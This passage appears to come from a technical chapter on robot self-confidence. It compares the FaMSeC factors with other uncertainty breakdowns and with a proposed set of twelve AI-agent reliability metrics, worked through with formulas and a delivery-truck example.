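Two of the three components have clear counterparts in FaMSeC. Clarity is part of command interpretation, and the expected success rate resembles expected outcome. Familiarity is related to past performance but differs from it, because a robot can be familiar with a task it has repeatedly failed. The overlap is modest evidence that FaMSeC's division isn't arbitrary, since researchers with a very different kind of planner found some of the same distinctions useful. The lack of counterparts for model validity and solver quality fits the idea that those two factors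 are specific to model-based planners.

The combined score also loses information that the components contain. With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set to 1, a familiar task has an uncertainty of 1 both when the instruction is ambiguous and when the instruction is clear but the task is certain to fail. The robot should ask a question in the first case and refuse the job in the second.

This breakdown might also miss the fog. The instruction "Take these to the shop" is as clear and familiar in fog as on any other morning, so none of the three components would change unless the scene description given to the planner mentions the weather.

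### Dividing reliability by observed behavior

An evaluator can also ignore an agent's internal steps and divide up what it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics for AI agents in four groups:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs give similar results, follow similar steps and use similar resources
- robustness, or how well the agent copes with faults, changes in its environment and rephrased instructions
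- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks set constraints and how much harm results

These groups were chosen because the same concerns recur in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, and because an average success rate hides them. Tests of 15 models on two benchmarks showed that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

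Their metrics are meant to be independent of the agent's capability. For a task with a success rate of $p$, for example, the consistency of outcomes is $(2p-1)^2$. A truck that always delivers and a truck that the gang always catches both score 1, while a truck that succeeds half the time scores 0. FaMSeC's expected-outcome score would clearly separate the first two trucks. But FaMSeC has no score for whether the truck takes a similar route each time, which could matter to someone auditing its journeys.

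The robustness metrics would suit the fog problem well. Testers could run the same deliveries with working and faulty sensors, then divide the success rate with faulty sensors by the rate with working ones. If the rate falls from 90% to 45%, robustness is 0.5. This method works for any agent, including one that learned its actions directly. But the ratio describes the agent in general rather than this morning's delivery, and it doesn't show whether the sensors, the map or the policy needs work.

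Predictability has no counterpart among the five factors because it measures whether the agent's confidence is accurate. In FaMSeC, that is a way to check the scores rather than one of the scores.

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall score but leave safety out, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where severity is at most 1. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm on 1% of its tasks therefore gets 0.99, which looks excellent even when reported separately. A rare disaster can lower FaMSeC's expected-outcome score much more, because that score doesn't cap the size of a loss. For this reason, the earlier task with a 99% chance of success scored only 0.
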